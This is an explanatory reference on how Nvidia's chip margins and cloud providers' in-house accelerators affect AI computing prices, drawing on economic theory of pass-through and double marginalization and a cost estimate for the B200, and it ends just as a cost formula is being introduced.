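# Hardware margin in AI cloud pricing: how chip vendors' markups reach customers, and what changes when a cloud designs its own chips

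## The two supply chains behind rented AI computing

Most companies that train or run AI models rent the chips they use. They rent them by the hour from a cloud provider, a company that fills data centers with computers and sells time on them, or they rent them indirectly by paying an AI company for a model's output. The chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of AI, and the most common ones are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia sells its GPUs for several times what they cost to make. Google, Amazon and a few other large operators also run accelerators of their own design, and they pay Nvidia nothing for those.

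If Nvidia charges several times what a chip costs to make, the company that buys the chip pays the difference first. It may recover the money from the customers who rent from it, who may in turn recover it from their own users, or some firm along the way may earn less. A company that designs its own chip can pass the saving on in a lower price or keep it.

### Margin, markup and what a designer saves

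Gross margin is revenue minus the cost of the goods sold, as a share of revenue. Markup is the same difference as a share of cost. In the quarter to July 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion and a cost of revenue of $24.1 billion. The difference, $72.1 billion, is 75% of the revenue but 300% of the cost, so a 75% gross margin and a 300% markup describe the same sale. In symbols, with P for price, C for cost and m for gross margin:

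m = (P − C) / P, and therefore P = C / (1 − m)

At a margin of m = 0.75, the price is C / 0.25, or four times cost. A small change in margin affects the price more when the margin is already high.

| Gross margin | Price as a multiple of cost | Markup |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 43% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 100% |
| 72% | 3.6 | 257% |
| 75% | 4.0 | 300% |

Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the quarter to January 2027, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), a reprint of the company's release. The margin was 74.8% the quarter before, so the ratio of Nvidia's prices to its production costs would fall from almost 4 to about 3.5. Lower Nvidia prices or higher supplier prices could each cause that fall, and the difference matters to customers.

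The multiple of four is an average over everything Nvidia sells, including networking equipment and chips for personal computers, so the multiple for a particular GPU can be higher or lower. The quarter of the price that Nvidia books as cost is largely other companies' revenue, and it includes the profit margins of the firms that make Nvidia's processors and memory.

Operating margin subtracts the cost of running the company as well as the cost of the goods. For a chip designer, the largest running cost is research and development. Out of every $100 that customers paid Nvidia in the July quarter, about $25 went on producing the goods, $7 on research and development and a little over $1 on sales and administration, leaving $66 of operating profit. In the following quarter, to October 25, Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, an operating margin of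 67%.

The gap between the two margins matters to any company considering replacing Nvidia's chips with its own. Such a company avoids Nvidia's gross margin but takes on a design cost, the one-off expense of developing a chip, however many it makes. Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research in one quarter, but that was a modest share of its sales. A cloud provider that needs fewer chips must spread its design cost over fewer of them, so it saves less per chip than the gross margin alone would suggest.

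### The chain that runs through Nvidia

TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the processors in Nvidia's GPUs. It is a foundry, a company that makes processors to other companies' designs. Memory makers such as SK hynix of South Korea supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and is now an accelerator's most expensive component. Smaller suppliers make the base the parts sit on, join the parts into one package and test the result. TechPowerUp's reprint lists Amkor, Ibiden and Unimicron among the suppliers with which Nvidia plans to expand capacity. All of these firms charge more than their own costs.

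Nvidia designs the chip, buys the manufacturing and the parts, and sells the product with the margin described above. Nvidia and AMD both sell merchant chips, meaning accelerators that one company designs and sells to others. A server builder then mounts the GPUs in a machine with ordinary processors, networking, power supplies and cooling, and adds its own margin, usually a thin one. Even a thin margin adds more dollars when the GPU is more expensive. A builder that keeps 5% of its selling price earns four times as many dollars on a part that costs it $40,000 as on one that costs it $10,000, so some of Nvidia's markup gets marked up again.

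The cloud provider buys the servers, houses them and rents them out. To make a profit, it has to charge more than it spends on hardware, buildings, electricity and staff. The companies buying the servers fall into two broad groups. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, are the largest data center operators. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are younger companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Their customers include AI companies, which use the rented computing to train and run models. These companies bill their own users by the token, a word fragment that models read and write as a unit.

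Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an example of the full chain. Nvidia reported in November 2026 that it had expanded Anthropic's access to its chips through cloud providers. A subscriber's payment to Anthropic therefore has to support Anthropic, a cloud provider, a server builder, Nvidia and Nvidia's suppliers. The chain is shorter when Meta buys GPUs to run its own products, which removes the cloud provider's margin but not Nvidia's.

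### The in-house chain

An in-house chip is an accelerator designed by or for the company that runs it. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium are the best-known, and Microsoft has the Maia series. The in-house chain begins with the same manufacturers. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that TSMC makes Meta's MTIA chips, and that Microsoft's Maia 200 uses a TSMC manufacturing process and 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Designing a chip therefore does not remove the foundry's margin or the memory maker's. When scarcity raises memory prices, a cloud provider with its own chip pays more, much as Nvidia does.

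When a cloud provider designs its own chip, the provider and a design partner take Nvidia's place in the supply chain. The provider's engineers decide what the chip should do, and the partner does much of the work of turning that plan into a design a foundry can make. The most prominent partner is Broadcom, an American chip company. It develops the MTIA chips with Meta under an agreement that runs through 2029, and it is designing a chip with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A design partner typically supplies ready-made circuit blocks, such as the ones that move data between chips at high speed, and may also manage the order with the foundry. It charges a margin for this, so an in-house chip costs its owner more than it costs to produce. The owner saves Nvidia's margin minus the partner's margin and its own design cost.

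Someone still has to build the servers, and the cloud provider still rents them out at a profit if it can. But the provider gets the saving first, and customers benefit only to the extent that it lowers its prices, which nothing in the supply chain forces it to do.

Analysts compare the two chains by total cost of ownership (TCO), which is everything it costs to own and run a chip, usually stated per chip-hour. An in-house chip has an internal TCO, the hourly cost to its designer, and an external TCO, the hourly cost to an outside buyer, who also pays the designer's margin. The distinction currently matters most for Google, which rents TPUs through its own cloud, sells whole TPU systems to customers such as Anthropic for their own data centers, and supplies TPUs to a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. The TPU is an in-house chip only where Google runs it. A customer who buys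 a TPU system outright deals with Google much as it would with Nvidia, as a chip vendor that charges a margin.

### Nvidia's largest customers have chips of their own

The two chains share many companies. Google and Amazon rent out Nvidia GPUs alongside their own chips, TPUs at Google and Trainium at Amazon. Oracle has chosen not to develop an accelerator, as IEEE ComSoc notes, and fills its data centers with chips from Nvidia and AMD, so the price of every accelerator-hour it rents out includes a vendor's margin.

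Nvidia's sales show how much the hyperscalers still depend on it. Its data center revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $107.6 billion. In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) cites Nvidia's finance chief as saying that $60.1 billion (56%) came from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion (44%) from all other customers. Tunguz sees a dilemma for Nvidia, because its biggest buyers are working to replace its products, while the neoclouds, which build no competing chips, rely on it for financial support.

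So far, hyperscalers' spending on Nvidia hardware has not fallen despite the replacement. According to the same Nvidia breakdown for earlier quarters, they bought $10.9 billion of its data center products in the quarter to April 2024 and $42.2 billion in the quarter to January 2026. Their share of data center revenue then fell from 68% to 56%, but only because the other group's purchases more than doubled. Hyperscalers' own purchases rose by more than 40% over the same nine months. Amazon does not appear to be cutting back either. Nvidia (2026) announced on its August 2026 earnings call that Amazon's cloud would deploy a further 2 million GPUs by about the middle of 2028.

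These figures don't show how many GPUs the hyperscalers would have bought without their own chips. It may have been many more. One reason they keep buying GPUs is that cloud providers rent out the hardware their customers' software already runs on, and much AI software runs on Nvidia GPUs. Another is that demand for computing has outgrown what any one supplier could provide.

The $60.1 billion also doesn't exactly measure purchases by firms with their own chips. When Nvidia (2026) introduced the grouping in May, it defined hyperscale customers as the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, which on a plain reading would include Oracle. The following quarter, it moved an unnamed company into the hyperscale group after that company's business changed. Nvidia groups sales by the buyer of the hardware rather than its user, so GPUs that a hyperscaler rents from a neocloud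 count outside the hyperscale group.

### From a purchase price to an hourly cost

Nvidia and the server builders charge once, for a machine, while cloud providers charge by the hour. To see what a chip vendor's margin does to a rental price, one has to turn the purchase price into an hourly cost. The usual method spreads the price over the hours in the machine's service life, adds the hourly cost of power and operations, and divides the total by the share of hours that the provider manages to sell:

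hourly cost = (purchase price ÷ hours in service life + hourly power and operations) ÷ share of hours sold

With P for the purchase price per chip, including its portion of the server and the network, L for the service life in years, o for power and operations per hour, u for the share of hours sold and 8,760 for the hours in a year, this becomes:

c = (P / (8,760 × L) + o) / u

The formula divides by u because a chip loses value and takes up space in its building whether or not anyone is renting it. An idle chip draws less power than a busy one, so the formula slightly overstates the cost of idle hours. Providers also have to estimate a chip's service life. One that expects six years of use books a much lower hourly cost than one that expects four for the same hardware, and neither can be sure its estimate is right until the chips are old.

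The simple version also leaves out the cost of money. A provider that borrows to buy its chips has to pay interest, and one that uses its own cash gives up a return on it. The standard remedy replaces P / L, the yearly share of the price, with a level yearly payment that covers both the price and the interest at a rate r:

P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

At 10% interest over five years, the yearly payment is about 26% of the purchase price, compared with 20% without interest, which adds nearly a third to the capital part of the hourly cost. Interest raises costs more for neoclouds, which borrow heavily, than for hyperscalers, which can draw on large profits.

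The chip vendor's margin enters the formula only through P. Staff and rent cost the same whoever designed the chip, and so does power unless one design draws more electricity, so a chip at a quarter of the price does not cut the hourly cost to a quarter. Chips also differ in how much work they do in an hour. If an in-house chip costs 30% less per hour but does 30% less work in that hour, its owner saves nothing, so careful comparisons divide TCO by the amount of computing the chip delivers.

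If V is the part of P that goes to the chip vendor, and m is again the vendor's gross margin, then the provider must recover m × V / (8,760 × L × u) of that margin from each hour it sells, before interest. The provider pays the vendor m × V in full whether its machines are busy or idle, so one that sells 60% of its hours must recover 50% more margin per hour sold than one that sells 90%.

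## When a chip markup reaches the customer

A cloud provider needs to earn back the hourly cost of a chip, which includes the vendor's margin. The price it can charge may be higher or lower than that cost, because customers rent less when prices rise and other providers may accept lower prices. Economists measure the link between cost and price with the pass-through rate, the change in a seller's price for each dollar of change in its cost. If the rate is one, customers pay all of a rise in chip prices, and if it is zero, the provider absorbs the rise but also keeps all the savings when chips get cheaper.

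Much of the theory of how markups reach customers comes from work on taxes. For a cloud provider, Nvidia's markup is much like a tax on every chip it buys, except that Nvidia keeps the proceeds.

### Many competing providers

Suppose that many providers rent out the same computing and none is large enough to move the market price. Customers rent a quantity D(p) at price p. Providers pay a markup t on each unit, keep p − t, and offer a quantity S(p − t). The price settles where the two quantities match:

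D(p) = S(p − t)

If t rises a little, p must change so that the quantities still match. With ρ for the pass-through rate, and D′ and S′ for the slopes of demand and supply, that requires D′ρ = S′(ρ − 1), which rearranges to:

ρ = S′ / (S′ − D′) = 1 / (1 + εD / εS)

When the price rises 1%, customers cut their use by εD percent (the elasticity of demand) and providers expand supply by εS percent (the elasticity of supply). Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, trace this reasoning to Fleeming Jenkin's work of the early 1870s and extend it to markets with few sellers.

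The pass-through rate depends only on the ratio of the two elasticities. If a 1% rise in price leads customers to cut their use by 1% and providers to expand supply by 10%, the rate is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 91%. If providers can expand by only 0.1%, it is 1 / (1 + 10), or 9%. Over a few years a provider can order accelerators and build data centers, so supply is elastic and most of a markup reaches customers. Over a few months it is limited to the machines it already has, so almost none of the markup reaches customers.

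The formula holds only for small changes, and Nvidia's markup is large. For a large change, Weyl and Fabinger replace ρ with its average over the whole change, weighted by the quantity sold at each point. They also show that the outcome is the same whether buyers or sellers make a payment. If Nvidia gave a $1 rebate to a cloud's customers instead of taking $1 off the cloud's bill, rental prices would adjust to leave everyone as well off as under the discount.

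### One dominant provider, or a few

A provider with market power chooses its price, so its response to a cost change depends on how many customers each extra dollar drives away. In a simple example, demand is P = 10 − Q, where P is the price in dollars of a unit of computing and Q is the number of units sold. One chip supplies one unit and costs $2 to make, and there are no other costs.

A single provider that pays w for each chip earns revenue of (10 − Q)Q. An extra unit adds 10 − 2Q to revenue, so the provider expands until 10 − 2Q = w. That gives Q = (10 − w) / 2 and a price of P = (10 + w) / 2. When w rises by $1, the price rises by 50 cents. This pass-through rate of one half holds for any monopolist with a straight demand line and a constant unit cost.

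The straight line produces the half, though, and monopoly alone does not. Weyl and Fabinger's general formula for a monopolist is:

ρ = 1 / (1 + (εD − 1) / εS + 1 / εms)

The last term depends on the curvature of demand, and the middle term disappears if unit cost is constant. When demand is a straight line, the last term is one, so the monopolist passes on half of each extra dollar of cost. If demand falls exponentially as the price rises, the last term is zero and the monopolist passes on the full dollar. If demand has a constant elasticity of 3, the monopolist raises its price by $1.50. Weyl and Fabinger expect low pass-through for products that save every buyer about the same amount, and high pass-through for products that different buyers value very differently. AI computing is probably closer to the second kind, since a laboratory training a large model and a firm running a customer-service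 bot are unlikely to put the same value on an hour of it.

Weyl and Fabinger use a number θ that runs from zero under perfect competition to one under monopoly. With straight-line demand, constant costs and a fixed θ, the pass-through rate is 1 / (1 + θ). If n equal firms each choose how much to sell, as clouds roughly do when they decide how much capacity to install, θ is 1/n. Two such firms pass on 67% of a cost increase and four pass on 80%.

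A monopolist that passes on half of a cost increase still bears more than half of the loss. If the chip price in the example rises from $2 to $3, the provider raises its own price from $6 to $6.50, sells 3.5 units instead of 4, and loses $3.75 in profit, which falls from $16 to $12.25. Customers lose another $1.88 through higher prices and forgone use. The chip vendor collects only $3.50 more, so about $2.13 of the combined loss goes to no one.

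### One margin or two

The chip price w has been arbitrary so far. In practice a vendor with market power sets it, knowing how its customers will respond. Three arrangements of the same market give these results:

| Arrangement | Chip price | Customer's price | Units sold | Vendor's profit | Clouds' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm makes the chip and runs the cloud | none | $6 | 4 | $16, all in one firm | |
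| Monopoly vendor, monopoly cloud | $6 | $8 | 2 | $8 | $4 |
| Monopoly vendor, competing clouds | $6 | $6 | 4 | $16 | $0 |

The integrated firm treats $2 as its cost and charges (10 + 2) / 2, or $6. When the two businesses are separate, the vendor knows that a monopoly cloud will buy (10 − w) / 2 chips, so it maximizes (w − 2)(10 − w) / 2 and sets w at $6. The cloud then adds its own margin and charges $8. This is double marginalization, in which two firms with market power in one supply chain each add a margin and the final price exceeds what a merged firm would charge. Each firm ignores the sales that the other loses because of its margin. Customers do worse, and the firms together earn $12 instead of $16.

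Competing clouds can't add a margin, so they pay the vendor $6 and charge customers $6, the same price as the integrated firm. The vendor collects all $16 of the profit. If the vendor bought every cloud in that market, customers would still pay $6.

So integration lowers the price here only if the cloud tier had market power of its own. A cloud that earns a healthy margin on top of Nvidia's could design its own chip and profitably charge less than before, but a cloud that earns almost nothing above its costs has no second margin to remove. It is hard to tell which case applies from Nvidia's gross margin, since the vendor in the table earns a 67% gross margin whether customers pay $8 or $6.

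Defenders of vertical mergers, which combine a supplier and its customer, have used both results. *Invigorating Vertical Merger Enforcement* (2018) lists the arguments that Chicago-school scholars made after the US Supreme Court ruled in 1972 against Ford's purchase of the Autolite spark plug business. These included the claims that a supply chain contains only one monopoly profit, which a merger leaves unchanged, and that a merger inevitably lowers prices by removing a double margin. In the example, the first claim applies to competing clouds and the second to a monopoly cloud.

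Economists usually credit the idea of double marginalization to Spengler's *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950), but Linnemer's *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (2022) disputes this. Spengler gave an informal argument and a numerical example, and his main contribution was to argue that courts should not treat vertical integration as illegal in itself. Antoine Augustin Cournot had proved the essential result in 1838 for two monopolists, one selling the copper and the other the zinc used to make brass. A year later the American engineer Charles Ellet found that dividing a canal or railway line between two companies would raise the toll by a third.

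Linnemer's formulas also cover longer chains. With three monopolists in a row, the price in the example rises to $9, and each additional one halves the remaining gap to $10, the price at which customers stop buying. The third could be an AI company that rents from the cloud and sells a model's output. With only the vendor and the cloud, the total price is $7.33 instead of $8 if they set their margins at the same time, as Cournot assumed, rather than one after the other.

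A fixed chain of monopolists is a poor description of real AI companies, which compete with one another and do more than resell computing. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, model one company that owns a general AI model and two competing firms that adapt it for their own customers. When computing gets cheaper in their model, consumers and the owner of the general model gain, but the two competing firms may earn less even though they pass on the saving. This result is theoretical and has no price data behind it.

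### Contracts that remove the second margin

Double marginalization arises in the example because the vendor charges the same price for every chip. Large buyers often negotiate more complex pricing. Suppose that instead of charging $6 per chip, the vendor offers the monopoly cloud four chips for $19 in total, take it or leave it. The cloud sells all four units at $6 each, takes in $24 and keeps $5, up from $4. The vendor earns $11 after production costs, up from $8. The customer's price drops from $8 to $6 without a merger or a new chip.

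A two-part tariff works in a similar way. The vendor sells chips at their $2 cost and charges a fixed fee for access to them. The fee doesn't vary with the number of chips, so the cloud treats $2 as its unit cost and charges $6, and the two firms bargain over a fee below $16. The gain from integration therefore depends on assuming one flat price per unit, as *5 Highlights of the Much Awaited U.S. Vertical Merger Guidelines* (Rodrigues, 2020) points out. *Second Thoughts on Double Marginalization* (Kwoka and Slade, 2020) likewise argues that firms do not always need to merge to get the benefit. The US guidelines that prompted this debate described the removal of double margins as a common benefit of vertical mergers. The Federal Trade Commission withdrew from them in September 2021, and according to Cornerstone Research the majority's statement specifically objected to that description.

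It is less clear how far contracts solve the problem in practice. Salinger (2020), in *Comments on the DOJ and FTC Draft Vertical Merger Guidelines*, compares two firms in a chain to players in a prisoner's dilemma. They would do best by agreeing to limit their margins, but each then gains by breaking the agreement and raising its margin a little, so Salinger would be surprised if independent firms cooperated completely. Firms may also lack the information to set the right fee. The vendor in the example can do so because it knows the demand curve exactly. *Double Markups, Information, and Vertical Mergers* argues that this assumption makes two-part tariffs too powerful, and that when firms know less about each other, a merger still has an effect like removing a double margin.

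For chips, the objection is strongest where one vendor deals with a few very large buyers. A hyperscaler that commits to hundreds of thousands of GPUs is unlikely to pay the same unit price as a small neocloud. The terms of these deals are mostly private, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the double margin the deals already remove.

### An integrated firm with rivals

Integration can also lower prices through competition. In Salinger's example, one supplier sells an input to two competing sellers. The input costs nothing to make, and the demand for each seller's product falls with its own price and rises with the other's:

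Q1 = 10 − 2p1 + p2

Q2 = 10 + p1 − 2p2

When all three firms are independent, the supplier charges $5 for the input and both sellers charge $6.67. If the supplier merges with the first seller, that seller's price drops to $3.96. The rival now faces a cheaper competitor and would buy less of the input at $5, so the merged firm maximizes its profit by cutting the input price to $4.70. The rival's price then falls to $5.84, so its customers gain too.

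The size of the drop depends on how the merged firm's sales arm treats the cost of its input. It charges $3.96 if it sets its price as though the input were free. But each customer it takes from the rival also loses the merged firm an input sale worth nearly $5. If the firm counts that lost income as an opportunity cost, the same equations give prices of $5.30 for the merged firm and $6.29 for the rival. Both are still below $6.67, but the merged firm's discount is about half as large. Salinger adds that the result is sensitive to the shape of demand, and that with curved demand lines this kind of model tends to produce at least some price increases.

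### When capacity is fixed

All these cases let the quantity adjust. Now go back to the demand line P = 10 − Q and suppose that the industry has the chips, buildings and electricity for two units and cannot add more this year. Two units sell for $8 each, whatever the chips cost. With competing clouds, the vendor's price changes only the division of the money:

| Chip price | Customer's price | Vendor's income above cost | Clouds' income above cost |
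|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $8 | $0 | $12 |
| $4 | $8 | $4 | $8 |
| $6 | $8 | $8 | $4 |
| $8 | $8 | $12 | $0 |

The $12 is a scarcity rent, income above cost that sellers earn because supply cannot grow quickly. Pass-through is zero until the chip price reaches $8, and above that, clouds would stop buying. A single cloud with market power would start to leave capacity unused once the chip price passed $6, because selling the second unit would then add less revenue than its chip costs. Merging the vendor with the clouds would also leave the customer price at $8, since the merged firm would have the same two units to sell.

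Who gets the rent depends mostly on what is scarce. If chips are scarce, the vendor can raise its price and take more of the rent. If chips are plentiful but few buildings have a power connection, clouds that own such buildings can keep the rent. If high-bandwidth memory is scarce, part of the rent goes to the memory makers.

The line for a $6 chip is identical to the double-marginalization case. Customers buy two units at $8 each, the vendor makes $8 and the cloud tier makes $4. Prices and profits alone are therefore not enough to tell a cloud with market power from clouds in a shortage. The difference is whether the clouds want more chips at that price. In the shortage, they would buy more at $6 and sell the computing for nearly $8. The monopoly cloud could buy more at $6 but chooses not to, because selling more would lower its own price.

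The vendor's margin still affects customers, but later, when clouds decide what to build. A cloud that already owns a chip should rent it out for anything above the cost of power and operations, because it has already spent the purchase price. Before it buys another chip, it needs to expect rents that cover the purchase price as well. With competing clouds and room to grow, building continues until the customer's price has fallen to the chip's price. If the vendor charges $6, the customer's price falls from $8 to $6. If the vendor charges $4, it falls to $4, and customers get six units instead of four. If the vendor cuts its price by $2 during the shortage, the clouds keep the savings at first, and customers benefit only as new capacity opens.

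It is hard to predict how quickly a chip markup will reach customers. A provider compares the chip's price with the rents it expects over the machine's whole life, so one year of high rents may not persuade it to build, particularly if it expects other providers to build too. Cheaper capital encourages building much as a cheaper chip does, which is one way Nvidia's financial support for neoclouds can affect rental prices without changing its GPU prices.

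### What a cloud charges for its own chip

Suppose one cloud designs a chip that does the same work as the vendor's and costs it $3, including the design partner's margin and a share of the design cost. The vendor sells to competing clouds at $6, so the going price of computing is $6. With no competitors, the cloud would charge (10 + 3) / 2, or $6.50. That is above the going price, so it does best by charging slightly less than $6 and keeping almost $3 on each unit.

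The vendor would then have to respond. If both firms could supply the whole market, they would undercut each other until the price fell to just under $3, because the cloud could not go below $3 and the vendor, with a cost of $2, could. Customers would gain a great deal because the firms competed, not because the cloud chose to pass on the savings from its cheaper chip.

A cloud with limited capacity has no reason to start such a contest. If it has enough of its own chips for only one unit, offering that unit at $4 would bring no more business than offering it at the market price. With that unit already served, the vendor faces the demand line P = 9 − Q and lowers its price to $5.50, and competing clouds follow. A second in-house unit lowers the price to $5. The 50-cent drop per unit doesn't depend on what the in-house chip costs. Customers benefit from the additional computing, while the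 cloud keeps the difference between its $3 cost and the market price.

Weyl and Fabinger generalize this result, showing that a unit of outside supply increases the total quantity by the pass-through rate, which is one half here. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2021), in a correction also titled *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, showed that Weyl and Fabinger's formulas based on outside supply are exact only for the first small addition of supply or when demand is a straight line, as in the example.

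Opportunity cost can keep the price high even when a cloud has no rival's price to match. Google and Amazon rent out their chips and also use them in their own products. If a company could earn $7 by using its last available chip in its own product, it would be $1 worse off renting the chip out for $6, even though the chip cost $3 to make.

The same reasoning applies when a cloud sells its chips to other companies for use in their own data centers. Salinger observes that the lowest price an integrated firm would accept for supplying a rival is higher than an independent supplier's, because the rival takes some of its sales from the integrated firm. Suppose the cloud makes $2.50 on each unit it rents out, and half of the buyer's customers would otherwise have rented from the cloud. The cloud's minimum price is then $3 + 0.5 × $2.50 = $4.25, instead of $3.

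However, customers with software written for Nvidia's GPUs have to spend money to move it to an in-house chip. If the move costs the equivalent of $1 per unit of computing and a GPU costs $6 per unit, they will pay no more than $5 per unit for the in-house chip. The cloud may therefore have to set its price well below the GPU price to win these customers, so a low price does not necessarily mean that it is passing on its saving.

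### A cloud that rents out both

A cloud that rents out both Nvidia's GPUs and its own chips has a reason to raise the price of the GPUs. Suppose it earns $1 an hour on either chip. If it raises the GPU price and ten customers give up their GPUs, and four of them switch to the in-house chip, the cloud recovers $4 an hour. If the cost of the in-house chip then falls so that the cloud earns $3 an hour on it, the same four customers bring in $12, and a GPU price rise that was unprofitable before may become profitable. Economists call this the Edgeworth-Salinger effect. Francis Edgeworth showed in 1897 that a tax on one of two competing goods sold by a monopolist can lower the prices of both, and Salinger applied the reasoning to vertical mergers in 1991.

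The lower cost also gives the cloud a reason to cut the price of its own chip, which draws customers away from GPUs and pushes the GPU price back down. If one firm sells both products and demand follows equations like those in Salinger's example, this downward pressure exactly offsets the upward pressure on the GPU price. The in-house chip's price then falls by half the saving, and the GPU price doesn't change. With other demand curves the GPU price can rise, and Salinger found cases in which both prices do.

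Luco and Marshall (2020), in *The Competitive Impact of Vertical Integration by Multiproduct Firms*, looked for the effect in American soft drinks. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo make concentrate, which bottlers turn into drinks and sell to shops. In 2009 and 2010 the two companies bought some of their largest bottlers. In many places those bottlers also handled brands of the Dr Pepper Snapple Group, which stayed independent and kept selling them concentrate at a markup. The bottlers were like a cloud that rents out its owner's chip alongside a supplier's.

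The purchases covered only parts of the country, so Luco and Marshall could compare price changes for the same drink in affected and unaffected places. They used about 49 million weekly observations of a product's price in a store, from 443 counties between 2007 and 2012. Before the purchases, prices in the two groups moved together, which supports the comparison. As a check, they compared drinks within the same store.

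Dr Pepper Snapple products from the merged bottlers became 1.5% more expensive relative to the same products elsewhere, while Coca-Cola and PepsiCo products showed no statistically significant change. Rivals' reactions may have blurred that comparison, because the prices of a shop's other drinks also change when one drink becomes cheaper. When Luco and Marshall limited the sample to places where such reactions mattered less, the Dr Pepper Snapple increase was 1.2%. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo products were 0.9% and 0.8% cheaper, but those decreases were still not statistically significant, so the evidence for the increase is stronger. The group's revenue from the affected products fell by 1.3%.

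The increase also matters for the argument about contracts. If fixed fees and volume discounts had already removed the bottlers' double margins, the mergers would have changed little. Luco and Marshall take their estimates as a sign that concentrate makers were charging a markup on each unit. They also cite two earlier studies of manufacturers and retailers that found evidence of more elaborate pricing, so the form of pricing probably varies by industry.

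The effect could be weaker or stronger for clouds than for bottlers. A shopper can easily swap a Dr Pepper for a Coke, but a company with years of GPU software cannot easily move to a TPU, and the fewer customers who switch, the less a cloud gains by raising its GPU price. On the other hand, a cloud that avoids paying a 75% gross margin may earn far more on its own chip than a bottler gained on a bottle of Coke. Nvidia could also respond by charging that cloud less for GPUs. Luco and Marshall allowed for this kind of response in an extended version of their model, and the supplier's price cut did not fully offset the merged firm's reason to charge more.

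## Nvidia's B200: from production cost to hourly cost

We can estimate how much of the hourly cost of computing on Nvidia's B200 is Nvidia's margin, using outside estimates of the chip's production cost and reports of its selling price. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose successor, Vera Rubin, only began shipping in August 2026.

### What the chip costs to make

Nvidia doesn't publish the production cost of individual chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* that a B200 costs between $5,700 and $7,300 to produce, with a central estimate of $6,400.

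| Component | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 gigabytes | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 16% |
| Processor, in two pieces | $900 | 14% |
| Power parts, circuit board, assembly and testing | about $500 | 8% |

The last line is what remains after subtracting the other four from the total.

Epoch AI estimates the total cost by giving each uncertain input a range of plausible values, drawing from all the ranges at random many times, and adding up the cost each time. The processor and memory are among the easier parts to price. TSMC makes the processor on silicon discs called wafers. Epoch AI assumes that each wafer costs $17,000 and that 40% to 70% of the pieces cut from it work, most likely 60%. The two pieces in a B200 cost $900 together, which implies about 38 working pieces per wafer. For memory,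 Epoch AI assumes $14 to $17 per gigabyte, so the B200's 192 gigabytes cost $2,880 at the most likely price of $15. The B200 has 2.4 times as much memory as the H100, a GPU from the previous generation.

Packaging has no public price, so Epoch's researchers estimate it from TSMC's accounts. They start with the share of TSMC's revenue that comes from advanced packaging, estimate how much of that comes from the process Nvidia uses and how much of that process Nvidia buys, and divide by 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips. The weakest step is estimating Nvidia's share of the revenue, because public reports cover only its share of TSMC's packaging capacity. The estimate assumes that Nvidia's revenue share is between 1 and 1.3 times its capacity share.

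Packaging also destroys parts, because neither the processor nor the memory can be recovered from a finished package that fails its test. A B200 contains $3,800 worth of the two, so if 79% of packages pass, Nvidia spends about $4,800 on them per working package, which accounts for the extra $1,000. That loss could be as low as $420 or as high as $1,700, and this uncertainty alone moves the total from about $5,800 to $7,100, nearly the whole range. When memory prices rise, Nvidia's cost per working B200 rises by more than the price increase, because Nvidia also pays more for the memory lost in failed packages.

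Some evidence supports this kind of estimate. In April 2025, new US export restrictions stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a GPU for the Chinese market, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 stock. Epoch AI divided that sum by its estimate of the H20's production cost and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches independent reports of how many were left unsold. But the H20 used an older, more reliable packaging process, so the match doesn't test the failure rate assumed for the B200.

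### The chip's margin and the company's margin

Buyers reportedly pay $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200. At the $35,000 midpoint, the price is about 5.5 times the $6,400 production cost, which gives Nvidia a gross margin of 82% on the chip. The margin is 79% at the bottom of the price range and 84% at the top. Nvidia's company-wide adjusted gross margin was 74.9% in the quarter to October 2026.

The seven-point gap means that Nvidia spends an average of $25 to produce $100 of sales, but only $18 to produce $100 of B200s. Lower-margin products outside the data center explain a little of the gap. S&P Global (2026) put the gross margin of Nvidia's gaming business at about 58% in the quarter to July, but all products outside the data center brought in only about $7 billion of that quarter's $96 billion in revenue. Even if all of that $7 billion earned the gaming margin, the data center business's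 margin would have been about 76%.

Most of the gap must therefore come from within the data center business. Epoch AI notes that most Blackwell revenue comes from boards, trays and larger systems rather than bare chips, and that Nvidia probably earns lower margins on the other components in them. If Nvidia sold a $35,000 chip with $10,000 of networking, ordinary processors and other parts that cost it $5,000, its margin on the bundle would be 75%. This split is hypothetical, since Nvidia doesn't publish margins for its networking equipment or its systems, but a modest amount of lower-margin hardware is enough to close the gap.

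Nvidia's accounts also include some costs that aren't part of any chip it sells, such as the H20 write-off. The B200 estimate compares the chip's margin with Nvidia's company-wide margin of about 73% in late 2025, and memory prices have risen sharply since then. If memory cost twice as much per gigabyte, the B200 would cost about $10,100 to make, and a price of $35,000 would leave a margin of 71%.

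Neither margin accounts for operating expenses, such as designing the chip and writing its software. Operating expenses came to $9.2 billion in the October quarter, about 8% of revenue. The B200 estimate also excludes the network that connects the chips and the building that houses them, which the buyer pays for separately.

### What the margin adds to an hour

Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, gives a simple model for turning a chip's price into an hourly cost. Satoshi Matsuoka works at the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan. The model follows the formula in the first section of this reference, with every hour in use and no interest:

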